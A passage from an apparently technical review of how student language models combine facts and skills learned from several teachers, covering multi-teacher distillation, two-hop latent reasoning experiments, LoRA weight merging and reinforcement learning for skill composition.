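Weighting the teachers recovered skills that averaging had damaged, though averaging still beat single-teacher distillation with the Qwen student. Nearly half of COMPACT's lead over averaging for that student came from GPQA-Diamond, which has only 198 questions. Each comparison method used its original training settings, so the methods may have trained on different amounts of data. Cui and colleagues compare their students with the teachers only on ratings of twelve skills, and COMPACT's student surpassed individual teachers on some of them. Two teachers belonged to the Qwen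 family and two to the Llama family, which were also the students' families.

When Cui and colleagues removed the first score, $G_k$, the student relied almost entirely on Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1, whose text was easier to imitate, and largely left out the two stronger reasoning models. Without a correction, a student may thus learn mostly from the teacher that is easiest to imitate. The full method favoured the simpler teachers on elementary problems and gradually shifted towards QwQ on harder ones.

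When a laboratory combines specialist teachers, the agreement score reduces the influence of a teacher that disagrees with the rest, even when that teacher is the only one with the right answer. The first score can correct for this, but computing it requires the right answer.

In *H-OPD*, Yin, Yao and colleagues (2026) train a student to reason about images using one teacher that can see them and text-only teachers that receive written descriptions. The method combines the teachers at each token according to their confidence, because one step may depend on reading the image and the next on abstract reasoning. They report better results than existing methods on 11 benchmarks. The method does not need an answer key at every step, but it requires the teachers' token probabilities, and a confident teacher can still be wrong.

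### A second teacher or more text from the first

A laboratory with a fixed budget has to choose between querying another company's model and querying its best teacher more often. Tian and colleagues compared these options using a 780-million-parameter student. The student averaged 71.3% with explanations from FLAN-T5 alone, 71.9% when additional explanations from the stronger teacher replaced the second teacher's, and 73.9% with explanations from both teachers.

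The second teacher therefore added about two points more than extra text from the first did, even though Llama 2 was the weaker teacher overall and came from a different family. The student with two teachers led on all six benchmarks, by 0.6 to 3.3 points. The largest lead, on BioASQ, is about four questions out of 123. The average gain is close to the one Chen found from voting among different models of similar accuracy.

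The experiments in *Exploring Knowledge Purification in Multi-Teacher Knowledge Distillation for LLMs* allow a second comparison, between students that each saw one explanation per question. The 783-million-parameter student averaged 62.8% with the best single teacher for each benchmark and 63.8% with a newer single-teacher method. When the router selected among four teachers, the average was 67.2%. The router had learned from extra labelled questions, but a method that learned to select during the student's own training, without those questions, reached 67.6%. Using all four explanations for every question gave 62.5%, despite four times as much text.

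A second outside teacher can therefore help a student more than extra text from the best one, and further teachers can help if the laboratory knows which of them to follow on each question. But both comparisons used old teachers, students with fewer than a billion parameters, and multiple-choice questions with answer keys. Frontier models share more of their mistakes, which should reduce the benefit of adding another teacher, although a larger student might be better at handling disagreements between teachers.

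The best choice also depends on whether the additional teachers are better at anything. In Fang and colleagues' experiment with separately developed teachers, the coding specialist scored highest on five of the six benchmarks, including both logic tests and one of the two mathematics competitions, but the method sent logic and mathematics prompts to the other two teachers. A laboratory with teachers like these might do better by taking all its text from the coding specialist.

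## Combining facts that came from different teachers

Picking the right teacher for each question does not help when no teacher has the whole answer. Suppose a student learns from one teacher that Russ is married to Hay, and from another that Hay was born in Showing. Researchers call "Where was Russ's spouse born?" a two-hop question, because answering it takes one step from Russ to Hay and another from Hay to Showing.

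The student could write "Russ is married to Hay" and then recall where Hay was born, or it could name the city immediately, working out the middle step internally. Models do far better when they write the step out.

### Experts who each know half the answer

Abreu and colleagues tested this with the invented world from their other experiments, which has about 25,000 people, places and other entities connected by 54,500 facts. Each simulated expert had one cluster of facts and wrote only true sentences about it. The student, a one-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.2, trained on 6 million paragraphs of single facts and up to 80,000 two-hop examples in which both facts belonged to the same expert. The researchers then tested it on about 65,000 two-hop questions whose facts belonged to different experts.

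With all 80,000 examples, the student answered 34% of these questions correctly without writing the middle step. It could have scored about 20% without combining any facts, by guessing the most common answer. If a question asks for a country, for example, it could always name the country that appears most often with that kind of fact. The student therefore seems to have combined some facts, but it failed on two thirds of the questions even though it could recall the single facts almost perfectly.

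Accuracy rose steadily with the number of two-hop examples. Abreu and colleagues explain why more examples might help by comparing two ways of fitting the training data. A model that memorises needs one entry for each of the $|D|$ two-hop examples. A model that combines facts needs one entry for each of the $|F|$ single facts, plus some fixed cost $c$ for the machinery that combines them. Combining is simpler when

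$$|D| > |F| + c$$

and if training favours simple solutions, the student should then learn to combine. With 80,000 examples and 54,500 facts, the condition holds as long as $c$ is below 25,500. But this argument predicts a switch from memorising to combining once there are enough examples, whereas the student improved gradually and was still wrong most of the time at the end. It is a rough guide at best.

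Varying the wording of the single facts raised the score to 37%, while varying the wording of the two-hop examples made no difference. Writing out the middle step raised the score to over 60%. For instance, when asked which award a film's screenwriter had received, the student first wrote the screenwriter's name and then the award.

### Facts learned in separate documents

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) ran a stricter test in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, the source of the Russ and Hay example. They fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and OpenAI's GPT-4o, on 693 invented pairs of facts, each giving a person's spouse and the spouse's city of birth. For 450 pairs, they also trained the models on the two-hop question, answered both with and without the middle step, to teach them to combine facts. For the other 243 pairs, the models saw only the single facts, in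 separate documents, and the researchers kept the two-hop questions for the test. They gave every question and answer in 30 wordings.

All four models learned the single facts and did well on the test questions when they wrote out the steps, but they did no better than chance when they didn't. For the two open models, the researchers could also check the probability given to the right city, which was about the same as for a city taken from another question.

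The models' failure does not seem to come from storing the facts in the wrong order. A language model processes its input through a fixed sequence of layers, and earlier research suggests that it stores many facts in particular layers. To answer directly, it has to recall Russ's spouse before it reaches the layer that stores Hay's birthplace. If the order were random, about half the pairs would be in the right order, and the models should have answered about half the questions. Balesni and colleagues also forced the right order by training the marriages into the early layers of Llama 3 and the birthplaces into later ones, but the model still performed close to chance.

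They then tried rewarding the model for representing the spouse's name in its tenth layer while it read a two-hop question. It learned to do this for the people in its two-hop training examples, but not for the people in the test. This result is less informative than the one on layer order because it doesn't show whether the model could have used the name on the test questions if it had represented it.

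These failures suggest that a laboratory could not easily fix the problem by adjusting how a student stores what each teacher supplies. Changing how the facts were presented worked better. Llama 3 answered some questions directly when both facts about a couple always appeared in the same training document, or when the prompt contained them along with facts about ten other couples. In the shared documents, though, Russ's name came before the name of the city, so the model may have learned a direct link between the two instead of combining facts. Text from different teachers will normally be in separate documents, but a laboratory could put several teachers' answers on a topic into one document.

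Llama 3 also answered some two-hop questions when it had learned one of the two facts in its original training. For example, the researchers taught it that an invented person's favourite programming language was Scala, then asked who created that person's favourite language. Across 17 sets of such facts, the model knew more than 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the real ones, and it answered roughly 20% of the two-hop questions directly. It had seen no two-hop examples, and the researchers could not explain why it did much better than with two invented facts.

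### Why the experiments disagree

The later study *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for both results. The researchers trained a small eight-layer model from scratch on 40,000 facts about abstract symbols. They showed the model 5% of the facts only on their own and used the rest to build about 270,000 two-hop training examples. The test questions combined facts from both groups. The researchers also trained a "looped" version, which sends its input through the same four layers twice instead of through eight different ones.

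| Had the first fact appeared in two-hop examples? | Had the second fact? | Standard model | Looped model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Perfect | 100% |
| No | Yes | Improves late in training | 97% |
| Yes | No | Near chance | 97% |
| No | No | Near chance | 84% |

The standard model could use a second fact only if its training had included using that kind of fact as a second step. When the model processes "Hay's birthplace" in ordinary text, its lower layers find the answer and its upper layers only pass it on. In a two-hop question, the lower layers are used to find Hay, so the upper layers have to look up the birthplace, which training on single facts doesn't prepare them to do. Balesni and colleagues had suspected a similar problem: the model's internal representation of "Hay" as an answer may not work as the starting point for another lookup. Looping helps because it runs the layers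 that look up facts a second time.

This fits the earlier experiments. Balesni and colleagues' 243 test pairs belong in the last row of the table, because neither fact had appeared in a two-hop example. The Scala experiment resembles the second row, because the second fact came from the model's original training, where text about Scala had probably mentioned its creator in many contexts. Abreu and colleagues' students had practised with facts from every expert, and many of the second facts in the test must have appeared in two-hop examples about something else. But 80,000 examples spread unevenly over 54,500 facts would have given the students little or no practice with many of them, which may be why they succeeded only some of the time.

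In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) found a similar divide in ordinary English. They trained small models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy, and added combined facts (such as the birthday of someone's friend) for only some of the people. With the best mix of training text, a model answered 76% of two-hop questions about people from that group, even when fine-tuning had not covered them. For everyone else it scored about 1% in every condition tested. The 76% probably overstates the models' ability to combine facts, because the added text may have contained the answers to some of the test questions. Karmim and colleagues suspect that the models learned associations about particular people and not a general method. On three-hop questions, the models scored about 1% for both groups.

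Training only on combined sentences that named the person linking the two facts did not help, and models scored 2%. Combined sentences that left the name out raised the score to between 54% and 71%, depending on the format. A teacher's fully worked explanations may therefore do little to help a student answer without writing out the steps.

This suggests that a student with several teachers will be best at combining facts in a direct answer when those facts are well known and appear in many contexts. If one teacher states an obscure fact only a few times in isolation, the student is least likely to combine it with anything from another teacher, unless the student writes out its reasoning.

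### Larger models without written steps

These experiments used small models or GPT-4o, which is now two generations old, but size alone may not be enough to combine facts reliably. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) trained models of up to 8 billion parameters from scratch on a trillion tokens of text. He then gave them three people's birth years, along with statements such as "Bob was born in the same year as Ann", and asked for Bob's birth year. Although the facts were in the prompt, no model reliably beat guessing. The largest standard models scored about 50%, compared with 33% for guessing, but most of that advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text came first. In Balesni and colleagues' experiment, a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters did better than chance on a similar task, so much longer training or later fine-tuning probably helps.

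Leading models have improved a great deal. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, asked models questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. They had to answer immediately:

| Model | Two-hop questions | Three-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

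Greenblatt chose facts that are unlikely to appear together and made sure that always giving the most common answer would score below 5%. The results for Claude and Gemini also depend on his adding the numbers from 1 to 300 after each question, which gives a model more computation without letting it write any reasoning. Without the numbers, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% and 18%. Google does not let users switch off this model's reasoning, so there is a small chance that it used hidden reasoning on some questions. No model did much better than chance on four-hop questions.

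OpenAI's Astra can apparently go further. In September 2026, Subramani, in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, compared it with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 prompts, running each at least 20 times. One group of questions asked for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The inventor was the one who gave his name to Belgrade's airport, and the questions identified Belgrade in increasingly roundabout ways:

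| How the question identified Belgrade | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| By name | 30% | 100% |
| As the national capital farthest down the Danube | 0% | 70% |
| The same, with the Danube as the longest river through Ulm | 4% | 62% |
| The same, with Ulm as Einstein's birthplace | 0% | 20% |

Subramani estimates that Astra can manage four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, and Sol two or three. His test was informal and he selected the questions, but he wrote many of them himself, so Astra is unlikely to have seen the answers. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* (2026), Astra also scored 100% on a lookup task with up to ten hops, compared with 63% for GPT-5.5. Lookup is probably easier when the prompt supplies the facts. Greenblatt found that Claude Opus 4.5 could chain three lookups perfectly when he gave it tables of the facts and repeated both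 the tables and the question.

Astra's design may be part of the reason. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), the model reportedly uses a looped architecture, though OpenAI researchers say the company limited how much it loops. Subramani suspects that looping gives Astra several chances to retrieve facts, which is how it helped Zhang, Wang and colleagues' small model. OpenAI attributes the improvement to Astra's greater general intelligence. Outsiders would need a comparable model without the loop to separate the two explanations.

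The tests of leading models all used facts from the models' original training, whereas a student would learn some of its facts from teachers' text. GPT-4o failed completely when the facts were newly taught. But it was a weaker model, and it is unclear whether Astra would fail too.

### Which facts to combine

Most of these limits matter much less when a model writes out its reasoning. Once it has written "Hay", it can recall Hay's birthplace as easily as if the user had asked about Hay. The facts do not need to have appeared together in training. A student that reasons in writing, as leading models do, should therefore be able to combine two facts from different teachers whenever it recognises that it needs both.

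A model sometimes finds its answer before it writes out the steps. *MicroLens* (2026) describes a tool for reading a model's internal states, which its developers tried on Google's Gemma-3-4B. They asked the model for the capital of the country where a celebrity was born and told it to think step by step. "Canberra" was already the top-ranked word in the model's internal state at the end of the question, before the model had written "Australia". This is only one example, and the model may have known a direct link between the celebrity and the city. But it shows that a written intermediate step does not prove that the model needed to write it.

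Writing out the steps does not remove every error, because small failures of recall add up over a long chain of facts. Abreu and colleagues' student answered only a little over 60% of two-hop questions correctly even when it wrote out its steps, although it recalled single facts almost perfectly when completing simple sentences.

A greater difficulty is that two-hop questions name the link between the facts, which practical problems rarely do. The student knows from "Russ's spouse" that it must find out whom Russ married. But suppose it learns from one teacher that a certain solvent makes a type of rubber seal swell, and from another that a new cleaning fluid contains this solvent. A user then asks why a machine has begun to leak since the factory changed its cleaning routine. The student can easily combine the two facts if it considers what the fluid contains, but the user hasn't mentioned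 a solvent.

The student also cannot check every combination. If each of two teachers has supplied 1,000 facts that might be relevant, there are a million possible pairs. The student needs some sense of which connections are worth considering, and none of these experiments measures that. A teacher's reasoning might show how to search for a connection, but the companies hide most of it.

Combining facts unprompted could also make a student more useful than its teachers are separately. A user who already suspects the solvent can get both facts by asking the teachers separately, but a user who doesn't suspect it won't know what to ask. A student that has learned both facts might raise the possibility itself. It would not have to do so reliably, as long as the user could try many times and pick out the right explanation.

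## Combining skills that came from different teachers

A student can also combine skills, such as working out what a mathematics problem asks and writing a program that computes the answer. This is harder to test than combining facts, because almost any large collection of text contains examples of two common skills used together. Weight merging is a cleaner test than most. Researchers train one copy of a model on each skill, merge the copies' weights, and test the merged model on tasks that need both skills, without training it on any such task.

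### Merging a mathematics model with a coding model

Task arithmetic, described earlier, merges specialists by adding their task vectors $\tau_k=\theta_k-\theta_0$ to the shared starting model. Prabhakar, Li and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Soups*, used a compact kind of task vector that comes from low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA leaves the original weights alone and trains only a small correction to them. For a layer whose weights form a $d\times d$ table, the correction is

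$$\Delta W=BA^\top$$

where $A$ and $B$ each have $d$ rows but only $r$ columns. With $d=4096$ and $r=32$, training adjusts about 262,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

To merge two specialists, the researchers added their corrections in each layer $l$:

$$\Delta W^l=\alpha_1^l B_1A_1^\top+\alpha_2^l B_2A_2^\top$$

This method is called learnable concatenation, or CAT, because placing the specialists' matrices side by side before multiplying gives the same sum. Some other methods add the matrices first and multiply afterwards, which gives $(\alpha_1B_1+\alpha_2B_2)(\alpha_1A_1+\alpha_2A_2)^\top$. Expanding this product gives terms such as $B_1A_2^\top$, which pair one specialist's matrix with the other's and had no role in either specialist's training. CAT has no such terms, and it learns the proportions $\alpha_1^l$ and $\alpha_2^l$ for each layer in a short extra round of training on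 a small sample of both specialists' data. Learned proportions worked better than setting every proportion to one half.

The main test was GSM-Hard, a set of 1,319 school-level word problems with awkwardly large numbers. In one, a grandmother cuts each of her pies into 425,558 pieces, and the model has to calculate how many pieces her guests took. The model writes a short Python program that computes the answer, so it needs to understand the problem and write working code. Both specialists began as Llama-7B, an early open model from Meta.

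| Model | GSM-Hard problems solved |
|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 5.91% |
| Specialist in code | 8.04% |
| Specialist in mathematics | 14.18% |
| One model trained on both sets of data | 18.8% |
| The two specialists merged with CAT | 21.11% |

### Problems that neither specialist solved

To find out whether the merged model solved any problem that both specialists failed, we need the size of the specialists' union. If $S_c$ is the share that the code specialist solves and $S_m$ the share that the mathematics specialist solves, the union is

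$$|S_c\cup S_m|=|S_c|+|S_m|-|S_c\cap S_m|$$

Prabhakar and colleagues assume that both specialists can still solve every problem that Llama-7B could. Both then solve the 5.91% of problems that Llama-7B solved, so the share solved by at least one specialist is at most $8.04+14.18-5.91=16.31\%$. The merged model scored 4.8 points more. Even if it solved every problem that either specialist had solved, about 63 of its 278 correct answers were to problems that neither had solved.

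The model trained on both datasets also exceeds 16.31%, by about 2.5 points. It resembles a student with two teachers more closely than the merged model does, because it learned the two skills from separate collections of text.

Fine-tuning often makes a model forget things, so the assumption may be wrong. If the specialists had no solved problems in common, their union would be 22.22%, which is more than the merged model's score. For the union to reach the merged model's 21.11%, the specialists could both solve at most 1.11% of the problems, or about 15. Llama-7B solved 78, so at least one specialist would have had to forget how to solve each of about 63 of them. Two unrelated models with the specialists' scores would both solve about 15 problems by chance. Models with a common ancestor should have more in common, because some problems are easier than others. The merged model therefore probably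 did solve new problems, though perhaps fewer than 63. Comparing the models' answers problem by problem would show how many, but Prabhakar and colleagues report only totals.

"Solved" here also means solved in one attempt, so a specialist might have solved some of the new problems with more attempts. Variation between training runs is a smaller concern, since the merged model averaged 21.63% over three runs, with a spread of about one point.

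Merging might also have changed only the form of the answers. The mathematics specialist solved 55% of the problems in GSM8K, which have the same structure as those in GSM-Hard but smaller numbers. It presumably had the reasoning skills for many GSM-Hard problems too, but failed because it made arithmetic mistakes or wrote faulty programs. If so, the code specialist may have contributed little more than a tendency to answer in code. Merged models wrote code more than 99% of the time, while the model trained on both sets of data did not always do so, even though the prompts contained worked examples of the required format. Prabhakar and colleagues do not report how often the mathematics specialist wrote code, a figure that would show how much of the gain came from format.

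Writing code reliably was not enough to score well. Other merging methods also produced code more than 99% of the time, but CAT scored 43% higher than they did on average, which puts them at around 15%, barely above the mathematics specialist. CAT seems to have preserved more of the specialists' knowledge.

The combination is still simple. Someone with both specialist models could ask the mathematics model to describe the calculation in words and the coding model to turn that description into a program. The merged model can probably do things that neither parent model can do alone, but nobody has shown that it can do more than the two could do together.

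### Other merges and their limits

Prabhakar and colleagues also merged a model trained on reading comprehension with one trained on biology textbooks, and tested the result on 200 biomedical questions. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred CAT's answers to those of every other method. But CAT scored lowest on word overlap with the reference answers, at 0.028, compared with 0.047 for the reading specialist alone. The researchers attribute the low scores to the long reference answers, and since no model reached 0.05, this measure is weak evidence about any of them. The evidence that the skills combined therefore rests on GPT-4's judgement.

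Akiba and colleagues (2024) had earlier merged a Japanese-language model with a mathematics model to solve word problems written in Japanese. They chose the merging recipe with an evolutionary algorithm, which tries many recipes, keeps the best and varies them. The algorithm needs a test to rank the recipes, and if that test includes Japanese mathematics problems, the search gets feedback on the combined task. The result is then less clean evidence of composition than CAT's. The task is also easy to divide, since one model could translate the question for the other.

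Merging may work less well with more than two skills. Prabhakar and colleagues had trouble finding a practical task that needs three clearly separate skills, so they used three prompt formats instead. The task was to count the words in a sentence that contain a given letter, and the formats differed in details such as spacing and capitalisation. A model trained on all three formats together beat every merging method. With only two formats, training on both gave worse results than training on one, and merging worked for some pairs but failed for another. Handling three formats of the same question is quite different from having three skills, so this is weak evidence about a model whose parents specialise in, say, coding, biology and chemistry.

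The choice of method also affects how much of each specialist's own skill survives. Ma and colleagues merged their specialists in mathematics, instruction following and software engineering. On their scale, where 0 is the shared starting model and 1 matches the specialists, plain averaging of the weights scored 0.328 and task arithmetic 0.857. The formula for task vectors suggests why. The average of three models is

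$$\frac{\theta_1+\theta_2+\theta_3}{3}=\theta_0+\tfrac13\tau_1+\tfrac13\tau_2+\tfrac13\tau_3$$

so each specialist contributes only a third of what it learned. The averaged model kept between a quarter and two fifths of the specialists' gains, depending on the subject. Task arithmetic can use larger proportions, but its results were uneven. It matched the specialist in instruction following and recovered only 73% of the gain in mathematics.

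A laboratory cannot merge closed teachers. Cui and colleagues found that averaging students that each learned from one teacher can lose part of what the students learned. It is more practical to train one student on text from all the teachers, but it is unclear whether that student will learn to use the teachers' skills together.

### Learning to combine from examples

No collection of text could demonstrate every combination. A model with $N$ skills has

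$$\binom{N}{k}\approx\frac{N^k}{k!}$$

possible combinations of $k$ skills, which grows roughly as the $k$-th power of $N$. With 101 skills there are 5,050 pairs, 166,650 triples and about 79 million groups of five. A model that can handle a random group of five must therefore be able to combine skills in ways it has never seen.

Suppose a model learns from two teachers, each with 50 skills that the other lacks. Of the 4,950 possible pairs of these 100 skills, 2,500 contain one skill from each teacher, so neither teacher's text will demonstrate those pairs. About 94% of the possible groups of five include skills from both teachers.

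Skill-Mix is a test based on this counting argument. A model is given a topic and $k$ language skills and must write a short text that uses all of them. For example, it might have to write two sentences about gardening that contain a metaphor, a logical deduction and a character with a mistaken belief. Another model grades the result. GPT-4 could combine five or six skills, while Llama-2-70B-Chat, a much weaker model, struggled with three.

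Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024), in *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, used GPT-4 as a teacher to find out whether smaller students could learn this. They collected 13,957 of its texts that had earned full marks, each using one, two or three skills. The texts that combined skills used only literary and rhetorical ones. The skills for the main test, such as logic, reasoning and common sense, appeared in training only one at a time. With Llama-2-13B-Chat as the student, the share of texts that earned full marks was:

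| Training texts | 2 skills | 3 skills | 4 skills | 5 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 4% | 1% | 0% |
| One skill each | 43% | 5% | 1% | 0% |
| One or two skills | 75% | 25% | 5% | 2% |
| One, two or three skills | 78% | 37% | 9% | 2% |

After training on single skills, the student could demonstrate one of them 87% of the time but could combine three only 5% of the time. If combining skills were no harder than using each separately, it should have managed three about 66% of the time. Training on combinations of other skills raised its success rate with three skills to 37%. The student had apparently learned something general about fitting several skills into one text, and it could apply this to skills it had only seen alone.

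The gain was smaller for four skills and almost zero for five, although the student reached 6% with a different selection of skills. Because GPT-4 wrote the training texts and graded the results, its grades might have been biased towards students that wrote like it. Zhao and colleagues repeated the grading with Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and still found the improvement. They also found that students learned more per example from texts that combined more skills. A set of 8,000 texts that included 2,000 three-skill examples worked better than 10,000 texts with one or two skills each.

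A lab with two teachers might therefore not need examples that combine one teacher's skills with the other's. If the coding teacher's text often combines several coding skills, a student might learn from it how to combine skills in general, including those it learned from the biology teacher. But the student in this experiment remained weaker than GPT-4, which could already do what the test asked. Skill-Mix also tests a loose form of combination, because a text can contain a metaphor and a deduction that don't depend on each other. In hacking or laboratory work, each step usually depends on the result of the previous one.

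### Rewarding correct answers to combined problems

Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations of the combined task, because the model tries different approaches and training rewards the ones that succeed. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen et al., 2025) tested whether this method can teach composition when each step depends on the one before.

The researchers wrote 25 functions that alter a string of letters and gave them uninformative names such as "func_16". For example, if one function removes vowels and another doubles every letter, applying them in that order turns "stream" into "strm" and then "ssttrrmm". They showed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the definition of each function and had it work out many examples. They then trained the model on its correct solutions, with the definitions removed from the prompts, so that it had to memorise what each function does. Training a model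 on its own correct answers in this way is called rejection fine-tuning.

The model then went through a second stage of training without definitions. The researchers used some of the functions for this stage and kept the rest for the test, so the model had practised the test functions only one at a time. The results depended on both the problems and the training method:

| Second stage of training | Two functions | Three functions |
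|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | Below 25% | Near zero |
| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | 15% | At most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |

Reinforcement learning on pairs also raised accuracy on chains of four functions from 1% to about 15%. Accuracy fell more on longer chains than independent errors would suggest. If a model solves 64% of pairs and its errors are independent, it gets each function right 80% of the time and should solve 51% of triples. The functions often lengthen the strings, which may make later steps harder.

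The models' mistakes also changed. Before the second stage, more than half of the responses to three-function problems ignored the composition, for example by applying only one function. After reinforcement learning on pairs of functions, none did, and most failures came from applying one of the functions incorrectly.

The ability partly carried over to a different task, Countdown, in which a model uses arithmetic on given numbers to reach a target. A model that knew the basic skills of Countdown solved 17% of the three-number problems. Reinforcement learning on pairs of string functions, mixed with single functions, raised this to 35%, although the training contained no Countdown problems. The same training did not help a model that lacked the basic Countdown skills. A student would likewise need to learn each teacher's skills before practice in combining them could help.

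Yuan and colleagues argue that their results challenge Yue and colleagues' finding, described earlier, that reinforcement learning mostly makes models more reliable at what they can already do. On chains of one or two functions, the starting model caught up with the trained model when given many attempts. But on chains of five functions, the trained model's lead grew from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 points with 1,024. Yuan and colleagues argue that such gains don't show up on most benchmarks because the starting models can already solve many of the problems.

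Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, report a similar result for a model whose earlier training they controlled completely. The model had learned to rewrite strings of symbols in simple steps. After reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer, it solved new problems that it had rarely solved before this training, even with far more attempts. Rejection fine-tuning helped at first but then stopped improving the model.

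Chained practice also helps with ordinary mathematics. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins existing problems so that solving each one requires the answer to the one before. Training on chains of two problems raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on chains of three to 69.4%, compared with 40.3% after reinforcement learning without chains. A 30-billion-parameter model improved from 58.5% to 78.4%.

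*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) represents each Countdown solution as a tree of smaller calculations. Models trained with reinforcement learning could handle more numbers than they had practised with, as well as new tree shapes. They learned shallow, balanced trees first and continued to have trouble with expressions that nest to the right, such as $a-(b-(c-d))$.

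### Studies that found little or no composition

Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They used reinforcement learning to teach Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct pairs of mathematical skills, with separate problems for each skill, and then tested it on problems that needed both. The model often improved greatly on the separate skills but usually gained little or nothing on the combined problems. For example, its accuracy on problems about rotating polygons rose by nearly 70 percentage points, from 13%, while the two best pairings gained only 7.5 and 15 points on combined problems. Replacing either skill in those pairings with a related one reduced the gains.

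This does not contradict Yuan and colleagues, whose model also failed to learn composition when it practised only single functions. Sun and colleagues never rewarded the model for combining skills. Their combined problems are also different in kind. In one example, the model practises finding the greatest common divisor of whole numbers and the real roots of a polynomial, and then has to find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials:

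$$x^5+x^3-x^2-1=(x^2+1)(x^3-1),\qquad x^4-3x^2-4=(x^2+1)(x^2-4)$$

The answer is $x^2+1$, which has no real roots, so a model that compares the polynomials' real roots will find nothing in common. It has to extend the idea of a common divisor to factors of polynomials, whereas a model that can compute func_15 and func_16 only has to apply one after the other. Reinforcement learning on this problem's separate skills brought no improvement.

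A sharper conflict comes from *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026), which tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model on arithmetic with 11 numbers disguised as arbitrary symbols. Some problems gave a starting value and a list of operations and asked for the result, while others gave the result and asked for the starting value. The researchers taught the model both kinds, then used reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems in which each answer fed into the next. The model made no progress, even though it could solve the individual problems. When its earlier training had also included chains of two, reinforcement learning extended its ability to the longer chains.

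In this study, the researchers did reward the model for combining skills, but it learned to do so only if it had seen some examples first. They acknowledge the tension with Yuan and colleagues' result but do not resolve it. Several differences between the experiments might explain it.

Yuan and colleagues began with chains of two, which their model could sometimes solve already, while Krishnamurthy and colleagues began with chains of three to five. The starting length matters because a model needs some successes to learn from. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem, it will succeed at least once in 16 attempts, the number Yuan and colleagues used, about 81% of the time. If its chance is 0.1% and it makes eight attempts, as in Krishnamurthy and colleagues' experiment, it will succeed at least once less than 1% of the time.

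Lucky guesses could also have interfered with the model's learning in the arithmetic experiment. With 11 possible answers, a random guess is right 9% of the time, and at least one of eight guesses is right 53% of the time. Training then rewards whatever reasoning came before the correct guess. Guessing a transformed string correctly is much harder, so a reward on a string problem more often means that the model applied both functions.

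Llama may also have seen many examples of composition in its original training, because Yuan and colleagues wrote their problems as nested function calls, a common pattern in computer code. That would make their result consistent with Krishnamurthy and colleagues' conclusion that a model must first see some examples. Yuan and colleagues also used a model about five times as large and 50,000 problems instead of 1,024, and did not penalise the model for moving away from its starting behaviour. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so it is unclear which matters most.

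*Select and Improve* also has a more encouraging result for a student whose teachers solve problems in different ways. The researchers trained models on worked solutions that reasoned forwards from the start, backwards from the end, or a mixture of the two. Reinforcement learning then produced these scores on longer problems:

| Method in the worked solutions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Forwards only | 57.0% | 58.3% |
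| Backwards only | 24.5% | 50.8% |
| Both | 47.0% | 95.7% |

The model that had seen both methods at first chose between them at random, then learned which suited each kind of problem. It far outscored the other two models, but it did so by selecting a method for each problem rather than by composing the two. After reinforcement learning, the forwards model solved 99.3% of the problems that suited its method and the backwards model solved 96.0% of those that suited its own, so sending each problem to the right model would have given nearly 98%. Still, the result shows how much rewards can add to imitation for a student with two teachers, because reinforcement learning taught the model when to use each method it had learned from the mixed text.

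### Why practice on single skills transfers badly

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, tested whether training on single operations helps with sequences of operations, and vice versa. They trained one copy of a 4-billion-parameter model on single operations, such as inserting a number into a list, and another on sequences, with the same number of training steps. The copy trained on sequences improved at sequences and usually did about as well on single operations as the other copy, which improved at single operations but gained little on sequences. Two models from other families showed the same pattern when a sequence mixed insertions with deletions. The gap was widest when a task split into branches whose results the model later had to combine. On these tasks, both copies got much worse as the problems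 grew, but the score of the copy trained on single operations soon fell to almost zero.

The researchers offer a mathematical explanation. Let $\epsilon$ be a model's average error rate on single-skill training problems. Its chance of failing a task with $T$ steps is then at most

$$C_T\,\epsilon,\qquad C_T=\max_c\frac{\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(c)}{q(c)}$$

Here $c$ is a situation the model may face, consisting of a skill and its input. $\mu_t(c)$ is the probability of that situation at step $t$ if the model has made no mistakes so far, and $q(c)$ is its share of the single-skill training. In the best case, training covers situations in the same proportions as the combined task, and $C_T$ equals $T$. A model that errs 1% of the time then fails a ten-step task at most 10% of the time. But if some situation occurs once in every ten combined tasks and makes up only one in a thousand training problems,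 $C_T$ is at least 100. With the same 1% error rate, the formula then no longer guarantees any success.

The situations that matter most when a student learns from two teachers may never appear in its training data, so that $q(c)=0$. For example, the student may have to apply the coding teacher's skill to something it worked out with the biology teacher's skill, and that kind of input may be missing from both teachers' text. The formula then doesn't apply, because it assumes that every situation appears in training. The student could score well on each skill separately and still fail the combined task every time. It may succeed, because models often cope with unfamiliar inputs, but we can't conclude this from its scores on the separate skills.

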